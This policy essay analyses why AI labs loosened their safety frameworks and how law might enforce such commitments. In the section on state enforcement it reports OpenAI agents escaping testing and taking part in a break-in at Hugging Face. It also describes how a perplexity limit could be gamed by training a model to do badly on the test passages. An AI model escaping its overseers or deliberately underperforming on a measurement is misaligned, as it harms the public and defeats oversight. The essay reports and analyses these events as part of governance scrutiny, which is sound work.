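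In the model, two equally advanced firms would also earn more by slowing down together once the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast each firm's profits grow when both race. If profits grow by 10% a year in a race and safety research moves at half the top speed, the threshold is about 5% a year. The firms may still race above that level, since each might expect the other to. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit. Restraint would be easier if firms also cared about harm to the public.

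The harm from carelessness also tends to come later than the benefit. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which a company makes 1.5 units of progress in a round if it works unsafely and 1.0 if it works safely. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company would make 13.5 units of progress by always working unsafely and 9 by always working safely. But each unsafe round adds to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end.

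More competitors may make the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

### Hermle and Leicht's prediction

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that safety frameworks would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. At the time, Anthropic had not yet weakened its policy, and OpenAI's was seven months old.

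The argument starts with the cost of computing power. A lab needs enormous amounts of it to stay at the frontier, and only large technology companies and a few big investors can pay. Those backers expect a return. A listed company like Microsoft would be taking a strange risk with its shareholders' money if it spent billions on a model that a lab might then withhold for altruistic reasons. It could fund a less cautious lab or build its own model instead.

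A lab that cares about safety has to behave like any other profit-seeking company, or lose its funding and fall behind. Hermle and Leicht thought commercial pressure would have this effect even if nobody at the lab had bad intentions. They also saw no outside force that could hold a lab to its safety framework. Meta had not published a framework at the time, and its business did not seem to have suffered.

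They accepted that profit and safety often go together, since customers want reliable products, but they worried about promises that would stop a company from selling something. They concluded that people concerned about AI should pay less attention to companies' own policies and more to legislation.

The labs' finances support the first part of the argument. Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025. It then made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That loss was about 4% of revenue, so Anthropic probably depended less on new money in 2026 than when Hermle and Leicht were writing. But it was preparing to go public, which gave it new investors to please.

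The prediction was largely right. Both frameworks were weakened where they might have stopped a release, and Anthropic gave much the same reason that Hermle and Leicht had. But "easily" was too strong. For more than two years, Anthropic kept its promise to pause, and it built its ASL-3 safeguards during that time. In November 2026, it delayed new models for safety reasons while preparing its share sale, when investors' opinions mattered most. Hermle and Leicht also expected little good from turning frameworks into law, but GovAI says the frameworks provided a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

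### Where competition fits

Competition between labs explains the two framework rewrites best, and the order of events resembles the game. Anthropic added its competitor footnote in October 2024, OpenAI added its competitor clause six months later, and Anthropic then dropped its promise to pause. Each lab could see that others had left themselves ways to avoid their commitments, which gave it less reason to trust them.

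However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was responding to a competitor that had gained by being careless. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and there is no sign that OpenAI has used its clause. Competition also does not explain every edit to OpenAI's framework, since the company made its threshold for critical cyber abilities stricter in the same revision.

Commercial pressure only partly explains the late safety reports. Google would have lost 22 days to its competitors if it had held back Gemini 2.5 Pro until it had written the first model card. But OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, even after the release, when writing one could no longer delay the model. A wish to save work, or perhaps to avoid setting a precedent for smaller models, explains that omission better.

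The compute pledge looks more like competition between OpenAI's own teams for the same chips. The researchers working on long-term alignment had no product to sell. Competition with other labs still mattered indirectly, because it made every chip more valuable to the product teams. But even if Google had also promised 20% of its compute, OpenAI's executives would have had to decide which teams would get fewer chips than they wanted.

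The military changes look like a response to a large customer, although the first contracts were modest. The $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's Pentagon deal was about 5% of the $3.7 billion in revenue that Lévesque cites for the company in 2024. The same amount was 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The companies may have hoped for much larger contracts later, and the government could also threaten a supplier's other business, as it did with Anthropic. Competition between AI companies helped the Pentagon in 2026, when Pete Hegseth could tell Anthropic that other vendors had not raised the same concerns.

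OpenAI's exit agreements have the least to do with competition. Jason Kwon dated the equity provision to 2019, three years before ChatGPT started the commercial race. The agreements let OpenAI control what outsiders could learn from its former staff, which any company with a reputation to protect might want. Commercial pressure may have helped to end them, because news of the terms could have deterred researchers OpenAI needed to recruit.

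Commercial pressure fits all seven cases if the term covers anything that might help a company financially, but that pressure was also present when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and when Anthropic finished its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Companies may have kept some commitments and not others partly because some failures were easier for outsiders to see. Outsiders couldn't check how many chips OpenAI's Superalignment team had, but they would soon have noticed a missing safeguard on a product that millions of people use.

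### Other explanations

Labs wrote many of their promises before anyone knew how to measure the risks. This explains some changes well, such as Anthropic dropping its sixfold safety margin and xAI replacing its honesty test. It does not explain the compute pledge or the missing reports, because labs already knew how to count chips and publish documents.

If poor measurement were the main cause of the reversals, we would expect corrections to tighten rules about as often as they loosened them. OpenAI's rewrite strengthened at least two rules and weakened at least five. This count is rough, and the changes differ in importance, but the direction of the imbalance is what we would expect from commercial pressure. The timing of some changes also suggests commercial pressure. Eight days before releasing a model that had to meet its security standard, Anthropic decided that the standard did not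 need to cover sophisticated insiders.

The political climate also changed after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, as the federal government became less interested in regulating AI and more interested in its military uses. This probably mattered for Google's principles and for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But politics did not start the pattern, because before Trump returned, OpenAI had left its alignment team short of chips and removed its ban on military use, and Anthropic had added its footnote about competitors.

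Anthropic attributes the changes to its policy largely to learning. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it wrote that it expected "to learn a great deal" from applying the policy. Holden Karnofsky also saw the original policy as a first version that the company would revise. Anthropic did learn that its tests gave ambiguous results and that some security standards were out of reach.

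It is harder to believe that Anthropic only later learned about the problem of competitors. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published a month after Anthropic's first policy, warned that voluntary commitments were unlikely to be universal. Karnofsky suggested in September 2024 that companies include "escape clauses" in case a less careful developer was about to overtake them. Yet Anthropic wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that companies could follow such policies "while remaining competitive in the marketplace". It may have believed this and then changed its mind as the race intensified. If so, it mostly learned how strong competitive pressure was, and the learning explanation largely overlaps with the commercial one.

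Some people blame individual leaders, above all Sam Altman, since OpenAI is involved in five of the seven cases. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz asked in the title of their New Yorker investigation whether he could be trusted, and in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026) they discuss possible fraud as well as OpenAI's safety problems. Altman's character may help explain why OpenAI presented some changes as if nothing had changed, but it can't explain why Google, Anthropic and xAI also went back on promises under other chief executives. Hermle and Leicht thought that treating Altman as unusually deceptive missed the point, because investors and compute providers would have pushed any leader in the same direction.

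These explanations predict different things. If competition is the main cause, a lab with a clear lead should become stricter, and labs should accept a burdensome rule if it binds all of them. If measurement was the problem, firm thresholds should return as tests improve. If politics mattered most, labs should promise more when a government starts asking for it. If leaders mattered most, a new chief executive should visibly change a lab's commitments.

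There is a little evidence on the first prediction. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Leaders caught in the two-lab game would say the same. But leaders can support a rule that does not exist yet without giving anything up, and critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the largest companies' profits.

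Internal documents would be better evidence. A memo showing that a lab had found a threshold unworkable long before it became inconvenient would support the view that the lab changed its policy because of what it had learned. If the documents showed instead that the lab had set a launch date and then revised the policy to fit it, they would support the commercial explanation.

### Whether ownership mattered

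Several labs expected commercial pressure and, as ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) describes, adopted unusual forms of ownership to shield their social purpose from it. Google did not, so it can serve as a rough comparison.

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI during all of its cases. The company's charter promised that, in the late stages of building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and assist it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The board acted most forcefully when it fired Altman in November 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, says he returned because of Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and staff whom OpenAI could not replace. It suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales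 call this "amoral drift", in which market pressure and weak legal limits gradually erode a company's social mission.

The public record does not show OpenAI's board approving or blocking the compute shortfall, the end of the military ban or the framework rewrite. The board did hear about the compute shortfall, because Jan Leike emailed it about the company's priorities. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, saying it needed to attract more investment. After public resistance, the nonprofit kept control, and in October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit with a stated social purpose.

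OpenAI made its most expensive known safety decisions, the Astra slowdown and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after this change. This suggests that restraint did not depend on the old structure. It doesn't show that the new structure made OpenAI more careful, because the company's models had also become much more dangerous.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a further check. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and none has a financial stake in it, according to Anthropic. The trustees may elect a majority of the board, though investors can trigger a failsafe against this arrangement, as Gadinis (2026) explains in lecture slides.

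*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 statement, says that the company's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, its board approved each weakening of the policy, including the footnote about competitors and the end of the promise to pause. The Trust does not appear to have objected in public. The trustees may have agreed with the changes, or disagreed privately and been overruled.

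The board was legally free to refuse. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the 2023 statement argued that a public benefit corporation's board could fire its chief executive and win in court, even if this greatly reduced the value of its shares, as long as it had properly considered shareholders' interests. The commenter doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

Two Google executives announced the new AI Principles in a blog post. Google had no separate trust or nonprofit to consult, and Alphabet's board is not known to have taken part in the decision.

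Lévesque concludes that all three companies end up putting their financial interests first in any conflict. That goes too far, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms when doing so might have cost it billions. Its structure may have helped, since a board that can lawfully put its mission first can support a chief executive who turns down money. But a determined chief executive at an ordinary company might have done the same. Gadinis argues more convincingly that a company's legal form determines who has authority over safety but not how they use it. All three forms of ownership left that authority with people who could change the promises, and those people changed them at each company.

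### Revising a promise openly

Some of Anthropic's critics think it did better to withdraw the promise in February 2026 than to leave it in place. GovAI preferred an open withdrawal to a promise that existed only on paper. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that officially breaking commitments now showed "higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

This judgement of the final step seems right. People who know that Anthropic no longer promises to pause can press for a law instead, which they might not do if they trusted an empty promise. By the same standard, OpenAI's deletion of its military ban was worse conduct than Anthropic's rewrite, even if the ban had mattered less in practice.

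Anthropic's openness about the change in 2026 does not settle whether it had misled people earlier. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Someone defending the change replied that there had been surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A third critic said that Amodei and Karnofsky had a conflict of interest, because Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares and Karnofsky would benefit through marriage. Their financial interest is a reason for someone without a stake to check their arguments, though it does not make those arguments wrong.

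Anthropic would have done better in 2023 to promise that it would pause only if its main competitors accepted the same rule, and to specify what they would have to do. Other labs would then have known how to hold Anthropic to its word, and nobody could have accused it of breaking a promise when they declined. However, Anthropic would also have received much less credit for a conditional promise.

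## What makes a commitment hold

No general law requires a company to keep a promise just because it made it publicly. Several older kinds of law can apply to some broken promises, but no court is known to have enforced any of the promises in the seven cases.

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, in some states, customers who lost money | A statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them |
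| Contract | The other party, and occasionally someone the parties meant to benefit | A definite promise in exchange for something, a breach and usually a loss |
| Securities law | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold the company's securities | A misleading statement that mattered to investors; most private suits must also prove intent or recklessness, reliance and loss |
| Public nuisance | Mostly state and local governments | Conduct that unreasonably endangers or obstructs the public |

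Consumer protection law works best against statements about the present. If a lab writes that it monitors all its tests when it doesn't, the statement is false when it is made. OpenAI's compute pledge was about the future, so a court would probably ask whether the company meant it in July 2023. Mira Murati's reported remark that the pledge had never been realistic would help show that it didn't, but the remark is second-hand. This law also doesn't stop a company from withdrawing a promise, as Google did when it deleted the section on weapons from its principles, because withdrawing a promise doesn't make it false.

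Researchers who joined or stayed at OpenAI because of the compute pledge would have the strongest contract claim over it. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a formal contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. But the promise must be clear, and this one could be read in at least three ways. The researchers were also paid their salaries, so they would struggle to show a financial loss. OpenAI's limits on military use are in an actual contract, but someone the Pentagon spied on in breach of that contract almost certainly could not sue to enforce it.

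Securities law has been of little use in enforcing these commitments because OpenAI and Anthropic were private in every case involving them. Google's parent company is listed, but its shareholders could hardly show that a model card published 22 days late cost them money. Anthropic's share sale makes securities law more important because people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a serious misstatement in the registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

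That gives a company a strong reason to warn investors. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning, in its amended filing of 10 November, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. A company can also protect itself from investors by disclosing that it may drop a safety commitment, but the disclosure does nothing to keep the commitment in place.

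### What state attorneys general can do

State attorneys general are in a better position than most plaintiffs because they can sue in the public interest without having bought anything, and can demand documents before they sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also supervise charities. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, they obtained undertakings from it, including one that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security matters.

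On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Much of the suit concerns dangerous conduct, but part rests on what OpenAI told people about safety. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly missed weeks of signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

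These are mostly claims about what OpenAI was already doing, so Bonta does not have to prove what its executives intended years earlier. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, but it does not address whether the earlier assurances were true.

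Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. A misleading web page might cost each defendant $2,500 if the court counted it as one violation. If the court counted a violation for each of a million customers who had read the page, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

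According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a figure outsiders could not have found for themselves. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages, so an attorney general may need a long court fight to learn more. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that Bonta's office had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws.

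In its June suit against OpenAI, Florida claims fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued five developers under California's Unfair Competition Law in November. They base their complaint on the technology's dangers, often quoting the companies' own leaders, rather than on broken promises. Private plaintiffs under this law must normally have lost money or property and cannot collect civil penalties. The nonprofits are asking only for an injunction.

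### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

Three newer sets of rules apply directly to safety frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a framework with measurable risk levels and follow it |
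| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has followed the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its tests for catastrophic risks.

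If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish the results of its dangerous capability tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it released the model, because the law covers models offered to the public regardless of how they are labeled. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so OpenAI would have had to publish a report on GPT-4.1 if the model was above that limit, even though OpenAI had stronger models.

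From January 2026, xAI's honesty limit was part of its legal framework, and a release that broke it could have cost the company up to $1 million. xAI could still delete the limit, as it did in June, but the law required it to justify the change. The new framework did not mention the deletion, so xAI may have broken that requirement unless it explained the change elsewhere.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 12 minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. A European fine of 3% of its revenue over that period would be about $1 billion. No American court has settled how strictly to read a framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denies breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute depended on the wording of a single table.

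New York's law resembles California's, but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California generally gives them 15 days.

The EU code has stricter requirements for what a framework must contain. Signatories must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. xAI's first draft, which had "X%" placeholders, would not have met these requirements. Because there must always be a level the model has not reached, a company must define its next threshold in advance. Anthropic had made a similar promise, but dropped it when it had not defined ASL-4.

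But companies can decline to sign the code, as long as they find another way to meet the AI Act. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code also requires less openness than SB 53. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, which argues against letting companies satisfy Californian law by signing the code, points out that the code mostly has them inform regulators and customers on request and treats public disclosure as optional. It would therefore have been less useful to the outsiders who noticed most of the broken promises.

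### The attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws like these. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override them. Gallagher notes that the White House's recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, so the United States could be left with no binding rule on frameworks at either the state or federal level.

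Neither the order nor the recommendations repealed SB 53, because an executive order cannot cancel a state law and the recommendations need Congress to act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, September 2026), the main sponsors of three states' frontier AI laws described the recent attacks by AI agents as a warning shot.

Companies may also challenge these laws in court. xAI sued to block another California law, which requires summaries of training data, arguing that it compels speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj thinks the case previews arguments against future transparency rules. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework also compels speech, though a court might find the public's interest in catastrophic risks stronger than its interest in training data.

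### Anthropic's second framework

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company decide most of the commitments in it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic, which had supported the bill, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Gallagher says the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

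If the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons failed for two weeks and Anthropic kept the model online, it would break the RSP's promise of protections at least as strong as ASL-3. California could seek a penalty if the RSP were also Anthropic's legal framework. But under the compliance framework as Gallagher describes it, the attorney general would have trouble finding a broken promise.

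When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, describing what it thinks good practice should be even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is a fair reason to have two documents, because a company that had to defend every change to a regulator might experiment less. Anthropic changed the RSP five times between February and July 2026.

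SB 53 also gave Anthropic a less flattering reason to put less in the legal document, because the law makes detailed promises riskier than vague ones. In 2024, Anthropic admitted four lapses in following the RSP. If the RSP had been legally binding, Anthropic could have faced four penalties, while a competitor with a vaguer policy would have faced none. Any careful lawyer would advise a company to limit what it puts in the legal document, so Anthropic's choice does not show bad faith. But that choice left the promises people cared about most without legal protection.

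Even if Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been legally binding, the company could have withdrawn its promise to pause by publishing its reasons, as it did.

### The case against fixed standards

Lawmakers could remedy this by setting minimum safeguards, but SB 53 does not set any. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, thinks the law may be better without them. According to Gallagher, Ball believes that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards and that technologists should lead.

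The labs' experience supports him. If California had written xAI's honesty limit into law in 2025, companies might still be failing models on honesty tests for playing a role. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety margin because nobody knew how large the margin should be. A legislature would have taken much longer to correct either mistake.

Ball's argument is weaker against rules that do not depend on the science. For example, a law requiring companies to give notice before they weaken a framework would not go out of date when models improve. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but does not want the labs to write them either. American accounting offers a possible approach. A nonprofit with technical expertise, not the listed companies, writes the rules used in their audits, and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit.

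Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Labs would choose among these bodies, so the bodies might compete by being lenient. The government would therefore have to be willing to take licences away.

### What would have helped in the seven cases

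Measurable terms and dates would have made the biggest difference to OpenAI's compute pledge. If OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, the team could have proved a shortfall within months. Precision does not make a company keep its word, and xAI broke its honesty limit within a week. But outsiders could see that breach just by comparing two numbers, whereas nobody can prove that Google broke its promise on "internationally accepted norms" of surveillance.

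Advance notice would have helped with changes that companies made silently or at the last minute. Suppose each lab had promised to announce any weaker rule 60 days before it took effect. Anthropic would have had to announce its change to the insider rule by late March 2025 or release Claude Opus 4 later. Google's employees would have had two months to object before the company dropped its weapons pledge. OpenAI would have had to announce that it was dropping its military ban, which instead became public when a journalist noticed. SB 53's rule is weaker because it gives companies 30 days after a change to disclose it. Advance notice would not have helped with the compute pledge, because OpenAI never formally revised its wording.

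An outside auditor could have checked OpenAI's chip budgets without publishing them and confirmed whether Google had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. But the auditor could not have objected to Google's new principles, because they contain no ban to enforce. Gallagher makes the same point about Anthropic's compliance framework, which would probably pass an audit because it is easy to follow.

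According to GovAI, a third party already reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its RSP. A new institute called AVERI is developing methods for verifying labs' claims. Anthropic says there are not yet enough established organisations for wider reviews. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them by promising to work with them. An auditor that depends on a lab for its fees may go easy on that lab.

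Protecting staff who raise concerns is most useful where outsiders can't see what a lab is doing. Former OpenAI employees revealed the compute shortfall, but only anonymously and after the team had closed. The protections described earlier would not have covered their complaint, and an auditor with access to the budgets would have been a more reliable check.

Promises that depend on rivals' conduct suit the two framework cases best, because competition did the most to weaken those commitments. GovAI praises Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's safeguards when they are better and cost about the same, and it wants other labs to copy that promise. This would spread inexpensive improvements, but for expensive ones, such as a pause, each lab in the two-lab game would still need to trust that the other would stop too.

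### Limits across the labs

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

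On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on a limit and show that they had adequate safeguards before going past it, and the limits would rise over time. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, with the advantage that a lab would not have to stop while its rivals continued.

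Labs that share a limit need a common way to measure it, and Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Calculating perplexity takes little compute and gives a single number, so there would be less room for the arguments over ambiguous tests that complicated Anthropic's thresholds.

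But a limit on perplexity would miss abilities that a model gains without getting better at predicting text, and labs could game it.

Suppose the labs agreed not to go below a perplexity of 6 without new safeguards. A lab with a model at 7 could use reinforcement learning to make it much better at hacking while its predictions of ordinary text stayed the same. The model would become far more dangerous without crossing the limit. A lab could also train a model to predict the test passages badly, to keep its perplexity above 6. Labs could use perplexity alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, but that would bring back some of the ambiguity.

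Nobody has yet agreed who would run the tests or decide whether a lab's safeguards were adequate. If each lab judged its own safeguards, the limits would have the same main weakness as the existing frameworks.

Joint promises also carry a legal risk that separate ones mostly avoid, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and several executives supporting the same idea in public may not amount to one. A detailed deal on limits would be much easier to prove. Congress could remove the risk by exempting safety agreements or having a regulator set the limits.
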